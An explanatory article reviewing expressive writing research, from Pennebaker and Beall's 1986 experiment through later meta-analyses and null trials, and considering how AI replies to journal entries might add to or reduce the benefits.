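# Expressive writing research and what changes when an AI answers the journal

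## Expressive writing, and the ways a journal can answer

Expressive writing means writing down one's deepest thoughts and feelings about a difficult experience, typically for 15 to 20 minutes on three or four days. Psychologists have studied it since the 1980s as a cheap way to improve health and mood. It is one tested form of journaling, which covers any regular personal writing. In most studies, nobody replies to what participants write.

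An answering journal is a writing tool or chatbot that uses an AI model to reply to personal entries, perhaps with a question, some sympathy or a new way of seeing the problem. Whether a reply adds to the benefits of writing or reduces them depends on why writing helps, and psychologists still disagree about that.

### The 1986 experiment

Pennebaker and Beall (1986) based the first expressive writing experiment, reported in *Confronting a Traumatic Event*, on a theory about inhibition, their term for holding back thoughts and feelings about an experience. They argued that inhibition takes physical effort, which wears on the body over time and makes illness more likely. Earlier surveys fitted this theory, since people who had never told anyone about a childhood trauma reported more health problems than people who had. If the theory was right, disclosing the experience should help, even on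 paper. Pennebaker and Beall chose writing over talking because a listener offers sympathy, advice and comparisons with other people's troubles, and they wanted to see what disclosure does without these responses.

On four consecutive evenings in November 1983, 46 healthy psychology students, 34 women and 12 men, each sat alone in a cubicle and wrote for 15 minutes. The researchers assigned the topics at random. Twelve students, the control group, described trivial things as objectively as they could: their living room, their shoes, a tree, and the room they were sitting in. The other 34 wrote about upsetting experiences of their own. Twelve of these wrote only about their feelings, 11 only about the facts, and 11 about both. At the end of each session, the students put their essays in a box by the door, marked with a number instead of a name.

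The essays were often painful to read. About a quarter dealt with the death of a friend, relative or pet, and a fifth described trouble with a boyfriend or girlfriend. One woman wrote that she had taught her brother to sail and that he drowned on his first outing alone.

Before and after each session, the students rated their moods and an experimenter took their pulse and blood pressure. The following May, staff at the student health centre counted each student's visits for illness without knowing who had written what.

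| What the students wrote about | Change in negative mood after writing | Average illness visits before the study | Average illness visits after it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trivial topics | −1.0 | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| Feelings only | +1.7 | 0.33 | 1.58 |
| Facts only | +0.6 | 0.27 | 1.45 |
| Facts and feelings | +3.8 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

The students who wrote about both facts and feelings were in the worst mood after writing, but theirs was the only group whose clinic visits did not increase. The count before the writing covered 11 weeks and the count after it covered 26, so their weekly rate of visits fell. The longer period also explains some of the increase in the other groups.

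The numbers are tiny, though. An average of 0.54 among eleven people is six visits, while the twelve control students made sixteen. One or two students who were often ill that winter could account for much of the gap. The statistical test gave p = .055, meaning differences this large between the groups would turn up about one time in eighteen if the writing topic had no effect. That just misses the usual cut-off of one in twenty.

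Pennebaker and Beall called the results "promising rather than definitive" and pointed out other problems. They had told the students at the end of the four days that writing might improve health, which could have changed how readily the students went to the clinic. Some students later started writing about their troubles on their own. Not all the measures agreed. The feelings-only group reported fewer kinds of illness on a questionnaire, but its clinic visits rose at least as much as the control group's.

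### The standard procedure

Later researchers kept the design but loosened the details. In *Writing About Emotional Experiences as a Therapeutic Process*, Pennebaker (1997) describes the usual form as writing for 15 to 30 minutes a day for three to five consecutive days. Researchers ask participants to "really let go" and explore an emotional issue that has affected their life. Participants may tie it to their relationships, past or future, and may keep or change topics from day to day. Spelling and grammar don't matter. The only rule is to keep writing until the time is up. The researchers promise confidentiality, and nobody gives feedback on the writing.

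Participants can write about major conflicts and stresses as well as trauma under the version of the instructions in Kacewicz, Slatcher and Pennebaker's chapter *Expressive Writing*. The chapter recommends leaving people free to wander from the topic. In its example, researchers asked professionals who had lost their jobs to write about the layoff, and fewer than half of the essays dealt with it directly. The rest were about marriages, children, money and health. If such wandering is useful, a reply that keeps the writer on the subject of the last entry could get in its way. But the evidence is divided. Vukčević Marković, Bjekić and Priebe (2020), in *Effectiveness of Expressive Writing in the Reduction of Psychological Distress*, cite a pooled analysis of earlier trials in which more directive instructions worked better.

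Expressive writing differs from other practices called journaling. A diary is a running record with no set topic or end date, and most of its entries concern ordinary life. In gratitude writing, people write about what they are thankful for, which draws their attention away from their troubles. Therapy is closer to expressive writing. Pennebaker notes that most therapies involve naming a problem and discussing its causes and consequences, which is roughly what participants in writing studies do. But in talk therapy, a professional also asks probing questions and keeps a conversation going, as Jones, Evans and Barfield (2021) describe in *The Utility of Verbal Therapy for Pediatric Cancer Patients and Survivors*. Expressive writing removes that person, and an answering journal puts an AI in that role.

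### What the trials compare

Researchers usually report the result of a trial as an effect size, written d. It is the difference between two group averages divided by the spread of scores (the standard deviation):

d = (average of one group − average of the other) / standard deviation

Suppose that after a study the writers average 18 on a depression questionnaire, the control group averages 20, and the standard deviation is 10. Then d is 2/10, or 0.2. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is moderate and 0.8 is large. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average writer does better than about 58% of the control group when d is 0.2, 69% when it is 0.5 and 79% when it is 0.8. With no effect, the figure would be 50%.

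An effect size is hard to interpret without knowing what the control group did. In most expressive writing studies, the control group does neutral writing, about something trivial such as the day's plans. Both groups write for the same time in the same setting and get the same attention from researchers, so any difference between them should come from what they wrote about. Other studies use a waiting list, a control group that receives nothing until the study ends. Its members have no task and no particular reason to expect to feel better, so almost any activity is more likely to look effective by comparison.

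A third option is to let the control group carry on as usual. Vukčević Marković and colleagues did this in spring 2020 with 120 Serbian-speaking adults. Half were asked to write about life during the pandemic for 20 minutes, five times over two weeks. The other half relied on family, friends and whatever services were available. A day after the last session, the writers reported more stress than the control group, but a month later the groups did not differ. This design tests whether people in that situation are better off taking up writing or carrying on as they are. It can't show whether writing deeply and personally raised the writers' stress, because sitting down five times to think about the pandemic might have raised it whatever the instructions.

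The choice of control group matters even more when a journal replies, because it is easy to confuse whether writing helps more than not writing with whether replies make writing more helpful. Suppose a journal that replies has an effect size of 0.3 compared with a waiting list. If writing without replies would also have had an effect of 0.3, the replies added nothing. If it would have had an effect of 0.4, the replies reduced the benefit. A trial can only distinguish these cases if everyone writes and only some people get replies.

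The classic studies were not designed to test whether a reply matters, since the researchers had deliberately removed replies. The closest early evidence comes from comparisons between writing and talking. Pennebaker reports that most of them found similar effects on mood, thinking and the body, whether people wrote, spoke into a tape recorder or talked to a therapist. This suggests that a reply isn't necessary, but only weakly, because the people who talked to a therapist differed from the writers in more than getting a reply.

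The timing of measurement causes a similar confusion. Baikie and Wilhelm (2005), in *Emotional and physical health benefits of expressive writing*, report that people usually feel more distressed and have lower mood right after writing, and that any benefits to health or symptoms appear at later follow-up. The 1986 students who wrote about both facts and feelings fit this pattern exactly. A study that measures people's mood one minute after an AI replies therefore captures a real outcome, but one that expressive writing itself usually worsens. A kind reply could easily improve mood at that point without improving health or symptoms over the following month.

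### Five kinds of reply

"Reply" is too broad a word to test. The differences are easiest to see on one entry, invented here, by someone who has just missed a promotion:

> They gave the team lead job to Colin. After six years, I found out from the group email, same as everyone. I said congratulations and then sat in my car for twenty minutes. I haven't told anyone, not even at home. I keep thinking I should have spoken up more in the spring, or that they decided ages ago and let me go on hoping.

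An answering journal could do any of these things with it:

| Kind of reply | What it does | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question | Asks the writer for more and leaves the answer open | "What was going through your mind in the car?" |
| Paraphrase | Restates the entry without adding to it | "You learned from a group email that Colin got the job, and you keep going over whether you could have changed it." |
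| Comfort | Offers sympathy, or tells the writer that the feelings make sense | "I'm so sorry. Anyone would be hurt to find out that way after six years." |
| Reframing | Offers a different interpretation of the event | "The decision may have had more to do with what the company needed this year than with your work." |
| Rewriting | Returns a new version of the writer's own text | "After six years on the team, I learned from a group email that Colin had the job I wanted. I congratulated him, but I was devastated. I see now that I had been waiting for someone to notice me." |

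The second half of the comfort example is validation, which means telling people that their feelings or views are understandable or right. It also adds a feeling, since the entry mentions twenty minutes in a car but never says the writer was hurt. The rewriting goes much further. It adds "devastated" and settles a question the writer had left open, whether the fault lay with her silence in the spring or with a decision the company had already made.

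Real replies mix these kinds, often within one sentence. "Could it be that they never saw how much you wanted it?" is phrased as a question but offers an interpretation, so for most purposes it counts as a reframing.

### Why writing might help

Which kind of reply is useful depends on what the writing was doing. On the inhibition account, writing helps because it ends the strain of holding something back. On the cognitive processing account, it helps because people work out why something happened and what it means, and come to understand it differently. On the narrative construction account, it helps because people turn scattered memories and feelings into an ordered story. Exposure is staying with a feared memory long enough for the distress it causes to fall. Self-distancing is looking at one's own experience as an outside observer, which may protect against rumination, the habit of going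 over the same distress without reaching a new view.

Baikie and Wilhelm doubt the popular idea that writing helps by releasing pent-up emotion, partly because people tend to feel worse right after writing.

These accounts can all be partly true, but they lead to different advice about the promotion entry. If the writer needs to work out what went wrong, a good question might help her, while a ready-made answer might do that thinking for her. If she mainly needs to stop hiding the news, the wording of the reply may matter less than whether she still feels free to write the next entry.

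### How many people take their troubles to AI

*AI-Mediated Mental Health Support*, a study of 584 adults who use generative AI, found that 29.3% had turned to it for emotional support, coping advice or other help with their mental health. Among those in severe distress, the share was 47.0%. Gawel reported these findings in November 2026 in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*. But a few weeks earlier, *General-purpose AI as a source of mental health support amongst 24,000 adolescents* (Okechukwu, Bear and colleagues, 2026) had reported a figure of 2.7% for students in English secondary schools and colleges.

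Both figures can be right because the surveys counted different things. The adult figure is the share of Israeli AI users who had done this at least once, according to Avi Blizovsky's (2026) Hebrew-language report on the science site Hayadan. The English figure is a share of all 24,132 students who reached the question, including those who didn't use AI, and it covers only the past year. The English survey was also conducted earlier, from February to May 2025, and its participants were 14 on average.

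The wording of the question probably also mattered a lot. The English survey asked students where they had gone for mental health support and listed AI platforms as an option alongside websites and specialist services. A teenager who had asked ChatGPT about a fight with a friend might well not have ticked that box. Okechukwu and colleagues think this framing may have lowered their figure.

American surveys support them. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) found that almost a fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 had used chatbots for mental health advice, and that most of these had told nobody. In the same team's earlier survey, from February and March 2025, the share was 13.1%. That is nearly five times the English figure, although both date from about the same time and both are shares of all young people. The Americans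 were somewhat older, and the two countries may differ. But the American survey counted advice or help when feeling sad, angry or nervous, which covers far more than "mental health support".

The health research organisation KFF (2026) found that 16% of all American adults had used AI for mental health information or advice in the past year. In *Barriers to understanding how many people use AI for mental health support*, Bodner, Lim and colleagues (2026) reviewed estimates ranging from 3% to 70% of AI users and arrived at their own estimate of about 27%. They are cautious about that number because surveys that verified who was answering averaged 19%, while online polls that did not averaged about 36%, and bots may have filled in some of the polls. They also discuss Anthropic's finding that 2.9% of conversations with its chatbot Claude were emotional. This is a share of conversations rather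 than people, and someone who has one emotional conversation may have hundreds about other things.

A reasonable estimate is that between a fifth and a third of adults who already use AI have asked it for support. These figures include every kind of request for support, from a question about panic attacks to a long account of a bad day, so the number of people who keep a journal that an AI answers must be smaller. The surveys don't measure how much smaller.

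## How much unanswered writing helps

On average, unanswered writing helps a little. The broadest estimate of the benefit is about d = 0.15, a third of the 1990s estimate. For depression in physically healthy adults, there may be no lasting benefit. If so, there is plenty of room for a good reply from an AI to improve on writing alone. A bad reply would have little benefit to undo, though it could still cause harm of its own.

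### The first estimate

Smyth's (1998) meta-analysis, *Written Emotional Expression*, averaged the results of 13 randomised experiments with 806 healthy participants. The treatment groups wrote about traumatic experiences, and the control groups wrote about neutral topics. Smyth counted only health outcomes from at least a month later. The average effect was d = 0.47, which Smyth considered at least as large as the effects of other psychological treatments.

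The benefit varied with what the researchers measured:

| Outcome | Effect size (d) |
| --- | --- |
| Bodily measures, such as immune function | 0.68 |
| Psychological well-being | 0.66 |
| Reported health, such as symptoms and clinic visits | 0.42 |
| General functioning, such as grades and finding a new job | 0.33 |
| Health habits, such as exercise and drinking | 0.03 |

Writing also raised distress in the short term (d = 0.84), an effect larger than any of these benefits. But the studies with the most upset writers did not show the largest benefits, so there is no reason to think that greater distress makes writing more effective.

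Some of these figures were fragile. One experiment with 40 people had an effect of 2.06, more than twice as large as any other, and without it the average fell to 0.41. The 0.66 for psychological well-being was even odder, because published studies averaged 0.25 and unpublished ones 1.04. Published effects are usually larger, since journals favor striking findings. Such a large gap in the opposite direction suggests that a few noisy studies produced the 0.66.

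Smyth also worried that Pennebaker, an author of eight of the 13 studies, might be unusually skilled at getting good results. But the average effect was slightly larger in the other five studies (0.57 against 0.42).

### From 0.47 to 0.15

Reinhold, Bürkner and Holling (2018) recount in *Effects of expressive writing on depressive symptoms* that the next few meta-analyses were less encouraging. In 2004, Frisina and colleagues pooled nine studies of people with physical or mental illnesses and found a small effect on physical health (0.21) and no reliable effect on psychological health. Two more teams, in 2005 and 2006, found no benefit for most outcomes.

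Then Frattaroli, in *Experimental Disclosure and Its Moderators* (2006), pooled 146 randomised studies, about eleven times as many as Smyth had. The average effect was r = .075. Here r is the correlation between which group people were in and how well they did afterwards. With two groups of equal size, it converts to d like this:

d = 2r / √(1 − r²) = 0.150 / 0.997 ≈ 0.15

With an effect of d = 0.15, a randomly chosen writer would be doing better than a randomly chosen control participant 54% of the time. The figure would be 50% if writing had no effect, and 63% with Smyth's d of 0.47. These percentages assume that scores follow a bell curve, and each is the share of the curve below d/√2, which is 0.106 for d = 0.15. The √2 is needed because the difference between two randomly chosen people's scores varies more than one person's score does. On a depression questionnaire with a standard deviation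 of 10 points, an effect of 0.15 is a difference of 1.5 points.

Smyth had illustrated the earlier result as illness in 61% of the control group and 38% of the writers. Those rates come from a standard way of displaying r, not from measurements of illness. The display is calculated as if half of all participants were ill and the rates in the two groups differed by r. With r = .075, it gives 54% and 46%.

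### Why the estimate fell

The two analyses used different statistical methods. Smyth used a fixed-effect method, which assumes that the true effect is the same in every study and that results differ only by chance. It weights each study by 1/v, where v is the study's sampling variance, so large studies count for much more than small ones. Frattaroli used a random-effects method, which allows the true effect to differ between studies. The weight becomes 1/(v + τ²), where τ² is the variance of the true effects. This makes the weights more equal and usually widens the margin of error.

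A random-effects model was the better choice because Smyth's studies differed by more than chance would explain, but it doesn't account for the drop. A rough recalculation from Smyth's published effect sizes and sample sizes, assuming groups of equal size, gives an average effect of 0.49 with fixed effects and 0.50 with random effects. The 95% confidence interval widens from 0.34–0.63 to 0.30–0.71.

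The drop came from the new studies. If all 13 of Smyth's experiments are among Frattaroli's 146, the other 133 must average about 0.12.

Missing unpublished results are probably a large part of why the early studies look so much better. Smyth looked for unpublished work by writing to published studies' first authors, and found that it had nearly the same average effect as published work (0.47 and 0.48). But these researchers had already published on expressive writing, so they were likely to be the ones for whom it had worked. A graduate student who found nothing and left the field wouldn't have heard from Smyth. Frattaroli included many dissertations, which students have to write up whatever they find.

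Some null results in this field go unpublished. *Finding meaning in life while living with HIV*, a paper about a new questionnaire, draws on data from two randomised trials of expressive writing, neither of which found a main effect of the writing. The researchers had published the first trial, a pilot, but not the second, which readers learn of only from the methods section of the questionnaire paper.

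Smyth had tried to rule out this problem by calculating how many missing studies with no effect would make the average statistically non-significant. It would take 199, or 117 without the outlier. But the calculation only tests whether the effect could be zero, so it can't rule out a much smaller one. Frattaroli's average was two-thirds smaller than Smyth's and still significant.

The other common explanation for the lower average, a change in participants, probably matters less than it seems to. Smyth's participants were healthy and often students, and the students gained more in psychological well-being than other people did (0.76 against 0.34). Later researchers recruited patients, caregivers and people under many kinds of stress. But Frattaroli found similar effects in people with and without a history of trauma. Effects were larger in people with physical illnesses than in people under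 psychological stress, so adding sicker participants shouldn't have lowered the average.

### The disagreement about depression

Reinhold and colleagues looked more narrowly at whether writing reduces depressive symptoms in physically healthy adults. They left out studies that selected people for trauma or post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), because they thought earlier meta-analyses had relied too heavily on such studies. That left 39 randomised trials with 4,009 participants, most of them students. The typical participant wrote for about 17 minutes on four occasions.

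Right after the last session, the writers were very slightly less depressed than the control groups (an effect size of 0.09). At the first follow-up, on average six months later, the difference was 0.03, with a margin of error from a harm of 0.09 to a benefit of 0.16. It was also 0.03 at the second follow-up. When the team removed one trial with an implausibly large effect of 2.1, the first follow-up figure fell to just below zero.

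Missing studies don't seem to explain this result. Reinhold and colleagues plotted each trial's effect against its precision. The plot was symmetrical, but it would have been lopsided if small trials with poor results were missing. They couldn't obtain seven old dissertations that might have qualified, but unpublished dissertations are unlikely to have found a large benefit.

Reinhold and colleagues also considered whether the participants had too few depressive symptoms to improve. In about 40% of the comparisons with the necessary data, the writers' average score at the start was above the cut-off for mild depression, and trials with more severely depressed participants found no larger benefit. The researchers concluded that brief, self-directed writing is not a treatment for depressive symptoms in people without PTSD, and suggested using it as the control condition in trials of other treatments.

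Five years later, Guo (2023) reached a more hopeful conclusion from almost the same amount of evidence. *The delayed, durable effect of expressive writing on depression, anxiety and stress* pooled 31 randomised trials, all with follow-up assessments, covering 4,012 healthy or mildly distressed people. The average effect was 0.12, with an interval of 0.04 to 0.21. The benefit emerged after a delay, the reverse of the pattern Reinhold and colleagues had found.

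| Meta-analysis | Trials | Outcome | Effect size (positive means the writers did better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smyth, 1998 | 13 | All health outcomes | 0.47 |
| Frattaroli, 2006 | 146 | All outcomes | 0.15 |
| Reinhold and colleagues, 2018 | 39 | Depression at first follow-up | 0.03 |
| Guo, 2023 | 31 | Depression, anxiety and stress | 0.12 |

The last two results differ less than their conclusions do. Guo's 0.12 lies within the margin that Reinhold and colleagues reported, although it falls well outside once the extreme trial is excluded. Guo also included anxiety and stress, which may respond differently. In Frattaroli's data, which Vukčević Marković and colleagues break down by outcome, the effect was largest for general distress (r = .102, or d of about 0.2), smaller for depression (.073) and smallest for anxiety (.051).

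The disagreement over timing is harder to resolve. In the 2018 analysis, only 22 comparisons had results from right after the writing, while 61 had a follow-up, so the early and late averages come from different sets of trials. The difference between them is therefore weak evidence that the benefit fades. The delayed benefit that Guo reports fits better with the rise in distress that most studies find right after writing.

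### What changes the effect

Meta-analysts have looked many times at whether some ways of writing work much better than others, and their results conflict. If some did, the low average benefit would matter less, because people could use those.

| Feature | Smyth | Frattaroli | Reinhold and colleagues | Guo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More sessions | No difference | Larger effect | Slightly larger effect | No difference |
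| Time between sessions | Larger effect when spread over a longer period | No difference | No difference found | Larger effect with gaps of 1–3 days |
| Instructions | No overall difference between past and current traumas | Larger effect with more directive instructions | Larger effect with a specific topic | No difference |

The meta-analyses also differ on gender. Smyth found larger effects in studies with more men, while Reinhold and colleagues found larger effects in studies with more women.

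Conflicts like these are expected when analysts compare studies with each other. Features such as the number of sessions aren't assigned to studies at random, and researchers who choose six sessions may also recruit different people or measure different things. Analysts also test many features at once, and some will look important by chance. The 2018 session result reached statistical significance only because the team used a one-sided test, which counts evidence only in the expected direction. Even if the effect is real, each extra session added just 0.03.

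The best-supported difference between trials is that writing helps more when people get more guidance. Frattaroli found larger effects with directive instructions, and Reinhold and colleagues found effects about 0.1 larger in trials with a specific topic. They recommend more than three sessions on one topic, with new instructions each time. A journal that answers every entry with a question does something similar. But in most of these trials the researchers wrote the instructions in advance for everyone, so the results can't show whether it helps to base the next question on what a person has just written.

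Reinhold and colleagues found no sign in several separate tests that severity of distress affects how much people benefit from expressive writing. But those tests compared whole trials by their average level of depression, so they could miss a difference between individuals within a trial. Such a difference might be expected, since people who feel fine have little to gain.

The effects also seem to depend on the type of outcome. Most of the meta-analyses that separated physical from mental health found somewhat stronger effects on physical health. In *Positive expressive writing interventions, subjective health and wellbeing in non-clinical populations*, Hoult, Wetherell and colleagues (2025) reviewed 51 studies of writing about happy subjects, such as a best possible future, a joyful memory or gratitude. This writing improved happiness, optimism and similar measures fairly consistently,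 but its effects on anxiety, depression, stress and physical health were mixed. The reviewers saw no clear differences by the number, length or spacing of sessions, and it didn't seem to matter whether people typed or wrote by hand.

However, they rated 32 of the studies poor, 19 fair and none good. The most common serious fault, found in 24 of the poor studies, was analysing only the people who finished. If writing upsets some people enough to make them quit, leaving them out makes writing look safer and more helpful than it is.

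### Null and harmful results

A single trial that finds no benefit is weak evidence against an effect this small. A simple comparison of two groups needs about 700 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting d = 0.15. The trials in the 2018 meta-analysis averaged about 100 people in total. Even if the benefit were real, a trial of that size would get a significant result only about one time in nine. The null trials still deserve a close look because some are among the larger and more careful ones.

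In *Evaluation of expressive writing for postpartum health*, Ayers, Crawley and colleagues (2018) studied women who had given birth 6 to 12 weeks earlier. They randomly assigned the women to write expressively, describe a familiar room in writing, or receive normal care, and analysed data from 564 of them. Expressive writing made no difference to mood, anxiety, depression or quality of life at one month or six. The trial had nearly 200 women in each writing group, enough to detect an effect of about 0.3 fairly reliably, so its result is stronger evidence against Smyth's estimate than against Frattaroli's.

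Poor compliance doesn't seem to explain the results. Only 29% of the expressive writing group wrote for 15 minutes on all three days, but the results were similar among the women who followed the instructions.

The expressive writing group's ratings of how stressful the event they wrote about was fell by 1.4 points on a ten-point scale between the first day and the third. But only this group gave these ratings, and people often feel better about a recent upset after a few days anyway. On the measures that all three groups completed, expressive writing showed no benefit.

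In the Serbian COVID-19 trial, the writers scored worse than the control group on both stress and overall distress, and Vukčević Marković and colleagues warned that writing may be harmful in such circumstances. The instructions may have contributed, since people were asked to write down whatever came to mind, without reading it back, while the pandemic was still going on. The recovery a month later is uncertain because the researchers had data from only 74 of the 120 people at that point. Their main analysis also left out anyone who had completed fewer than four of the five sessions, so the trial provides little evidence about people who found the writing hard enough to stop.

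In *Effect of Expressive Writing Intervention on Health Outcomes in Breast Cancer Patients*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2015) pooled 11 randomised trials with 1,178 women. Writing reduced physical symptoms for up to three months, but not beyond that, and had no effect on psychological health at any point.

There is less evidence for the physical benefit than there seems to be. Only three of the 11 studies used the symptom scale that Zhou and colleagues chose as their main physical measure. Two of those three have the same group sizes (21, 21 and 18 women), writing schedule and three-month follow-up, so they appear to be two papers about the same 60 women, whom the meta-analysis seems to have counted twice. The largest trial, with 507 women, measured only psychological outcomes.

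Studies of expressive writing among health workers are weaker than one review suggests. In *The Use of Expressive Writing in Healthcare Professionals*, Guasconi, Dibennardo and colleagues (2026) found seven studies and described writing as promising for stress, depression and symptoms of trauma. They called the quality of the studies "generally good", but only one of the seven was randomised, and they had assessed all of them with a checklist meant for randomised trials.

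The largest improvement in that review came from a neurosurgical intensive care unit, where average stress scores fell from 51 to 32 among the 31 staff, out of 58 who started, who completed five online sessions. In a similar programme for nurses, 1,103 enrolled, 154 finished, and stress did not fall significantly. Both programmes ran during the pandemic, when stress was rising and falling for many reasons, so a before-and-after comparison can't show how much of any change came from the writing. Guasconi and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems and recommend writing only as an addition to other support.

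### Is the average too small to matter?

There is a strong case for scepticism, because the benefit has shrunk as the evidence has grown and is now small enough for ordinary bias to produce. Participants know what they are writing about, so someone who has just spent 20 minutes on a divorce may expect to feel better, while someone who has described a pair of shoes has no reason to. Neutral writing gives the control group the same time and attention, but not the same expectation of improvement. Together with a few missing null results and some trials that ignored dropouts, that difference could account for an effect of 0.15.

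If expectation explained the benefits, the effects should be strongest in people's ratings of their own moods. Most meta-analyses instead found somewhat stronger effects on physical health. But many of the physical measures were symptom questionnaires, which expectation can also influence.

Frattaroli makes the usual defence of expressive writing, which is that it costs almost nothing. The argument is reasonable. An hour of writing needs no therapist, appointment or waiting list, so even a small average benefit could make it worthwhile. The postpartum trial provides some direct evidence on cost. Average spending on health services was £517 per woman in the expressive writing group, £657 under normal care and £721 among women who described a room. Describing a room is very unlikely to have caused the extra £64 of spending over normal care, so differences of this size may well be noise.

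The low cost of expressive writing also matters less if people don't do it. Ayers and colleagues invited 7,986 women, and 854 agreed to take part. A journal that answers might help here by getting more people to keep writing, even if it doesn't change what the writing does.

The other defence is that an average can hide large gains. An average of 0.15 could mean that one person in five improved by 0.75 and everyone else stayed the same. It could also mean that half the writers improved by 0.5 and the other half got worse by 0.2. Reinhold and colleagues suggest that people may differ in how they respond, because scores within the trials varied widely. But depression scores vary widely in any group, including one that does nothing. Better evidence would be changes that vary more among writers than among controls, or a trait that predicts in trial after trial who will benefit.

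Some traits may predict who gains most from writing. In the postpartum trial, writing seemed to help most when women started with mild to moderate symptoms of depression. Ayers and colleagues hadn't planned that analysis, and only 36 women in the expressive writing group scored that high, so they ask readers to treat it very cautiously. In one of the studies that Hoult and colleagues reviewed, caregivers wrote about intensely positive experiences, and those who found it easier to identify and describe their feelings improved more. In another, people who held back around others gained most. Hoult and colleagues point out that researchers had tested almost all of these traits in only one study each. If some people gain much more than average, others may end up worse off, possibly including people prone to rumination.

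Writing may well help some people a lot, then, but nobody can yet say reliably who they are. The small average effect also makes an answering journal hard to test. Even if replies doubled the benefit of writing, from 0.15 to 0.30, a study would need about 1,400 people, half with replies and half without, to have a good chance of detecting the improvement.

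## Disclosure: holding back, privacy and other people

The original explanation for why expressive writing helps is that it ends the strain of holding something back, but the evidence for this is weak. Writing about secrets has no clear advantage over writing about troubles people have already shared, and in one experiment women seemed to benefit from writing about someone else's traumas.

Writing about an experience may also make it easier to talk about with other people, and the benefit may come from those conversations. An AI that answers the journal could encourage people to have these conversations or make them seem unnecessary.

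### The inhibition theory

Pennebaker and Beall set out to test the theory that holding back takes physical effort, that this effort harms health over time, and that writing ends the effort.

Greenberg, Wortman and Stone (1996), in *Emotional Expression and Physical Health*, describe a later version of the inhibition theory that adds a loop. Suppressed thoughts intrude again, so people have to keep suppressing them. Writing breaks the loop by helping people understand the event, which leaves less to hold back. This version is more plausible but harder to test, because a benefit from understanding now also counts as evidence for inhibition.

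Either version makes testable predictions. Writing should help most with secrets, do little for troubles people have already talked through, and do nothing for events that never happened to them. After writing, people should spend less effort avoiding the subject.

### Does holding back make people ill?

The evidence that secrecy harms health comes mostly from surveys. Pennebaker and Beall cite a survey of people whose spouses had died by suicide or in an accident. Those who had not confided in anyone were the most likely to fall ill over the next year, and the less people had confided, the more they ruminated about the death. In the surveys on childhood trauma, the link between secrecy and poor health didn't depend on how much social support people had, so loneliness alone can't explain it. But the worst experiences may also be the hardest to talk about. Someone who was abused as a child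 may be less likely to mention it than someone who was in a car crash, and more likely to be ill for other reasons.

The 1986 experiment tests more directly whether holding back takes physical effort. The facts-only group had to describe an upsetting experience while leaving their feelings out, which is close to deliberate inhibition. If that took effort, their blood pressure should have risen, but their systolic pressure (the higher number in a reading) fell by an average of 3.0 points over a session, nearly as much as in the students who described their shoes and living rooms (3.9). Among the students who could write about both facts and feelings, it rose by an average of 0.4, with a large rise in the first session and moderate falls after that.

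Readings from 11 people after 15 minutes of writing can't show the effects of years of secrecy. The facts-only writers may also have had few feelings to hold back while concentrating on the order of events. Still, the result was the opposite of what the theory predicts.

### Writing about things that were never secret

To test whether secrecy matters, Greenberg and Stone in 1992 had 60 healthy students write about a trauma they had never disclosed, one they had already disclosed, or something trivial. The groups did not differ reliably in later symptoms or use of health care. Students who wrote about more severe traumas reported fewer symptoms in the following months than those who wrote about milder ones, whether or not they had told anyone before. That comparison is weaker evidence than one between randomly assigned groups, because people with severe traumas may differ from other people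 in many ways.

Greenberg and colleagues also describe a 1990 experiment in which new college students wrote about adjusting to college, a current stress they hadn't had years to suppress. They still made fewer medical visits than a control group. The researchers expected the writing to most help students who had been holding back or tended to conceal things about themselves, but found no such pattern.

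Frattaroli's large meta-analysis found mixed evidence for the theory. As the theory predicts, effects were larger in studies where people were instructed to write about something they had not disclosed before. But within studies, people who habitually held back their emotions benefited no more than others. The within-study comparison is more trustworthy, because studies with that instruction may differ from the rest in other ways.

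Greenberg and colleagues recruited female students who had lived through a severe trauma, such as rape, domestic violence or the death of a parent, on average about five years earlier. One group wrote for 30 minutes about their own worst experience. Each woman in another group read a plain summary of a different participant's trauma, imagined living through it, and wrote about how she felt. The researchers had checked that the event was new to her, so she could not have spent years holding back her feelings about it. A control group described the campus.

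| What the women wrote about | Average illness visits, month before | Average illness visits, month after | Women with any visit, before | Women with any visit, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Their own trauma | 0.12 | 0.09 | 12% | 9% |
| Someone else's trauma | 0.29 | 0.12 | 15% | 12% |
| The campus | 0.13 | 0.35 | 13% | 26% |

Both trauma groups made fewer visits to the campus health centre afterwards than the control group, whose visits increased. That increase was probably seasonal, because visits to the centre rose by almost half between September and November that year. Most of the women who wrote about their own traumas hadn't been keeping them secret. More than half had told someone within a month of the event, and only 6% had never told anyone.

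This result rests on only about 3, 4 and 11 visits in the three groups, though researchers often treat it as a serious problem for the inhibition theory. The difference was statistically significant only after the researchers had moved three extreme scores closer to the rest. A second test compared how many women made any visit. With the real numbers (3 of 33, 4 of 34 and 8 of 31), it gives a p of about .14. The published p, below .01, can be reproduced only by entering the percentages as though they were numbers of women.

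The experiment shows nothing about inhibition if the drop in visits was a fluke. Even if the drop was real, the theory could still hold, because all these women had traumas of their own and some may have drawn on them while imagining someone else's. When asked how far the essay reflected something they had been through, the women with the imaginary task gave an average of 3.0 on a scale from 1 to 7, so as a group they did not entirely deny a connection.

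The results for avoidance are harder to reconcile with the idea that writing ends the work of holding back. If writing did this, the women who wrote about their own traumas should have improved the most. A month later, all three groups reported avoiding thoughts and reminders of their own traumas less than before, but these women had improved the least and were more tired than the others. Greenberg and colleagues mention that one possible explanation is that writing made them notice avoidance they had been unaware of.

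The 1986 results only partly support the idea that people may need to stop holding back their feelings, whether or not the event itself is a secret. Seven of the 11 facts-only writers revealed something personal that they had barely discussed with anyone, as did six of the 11 who wrote about facts and feelings, yet only the second group's clinic visits stayed level. But if the idea were right, the students who wrote only about their feelings should have done well too, and their visits rose more than anyone's.

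Littrell, of Georgia State University, reviewed a wider set of studies and similarly concluded that bringing out strong emotion about a trauma does harm unless people also come to see the trauma differently. If so, an AI journal that only encourages people to express their emotions could harm them.

### Does a reader matter?

Expressive writing isn't always private. Pennebaker and Beall asked students to leave their essays in a box, and the students left 174 of the 184, which were then sorted by topic. They were writing for a reader who didn't know their names and would never reply. Frattaroli found larger effects in studies where people kept their writing, and also when they wrote at home or in a private setting. These comparisons suggest that having a reader weakens the effect.

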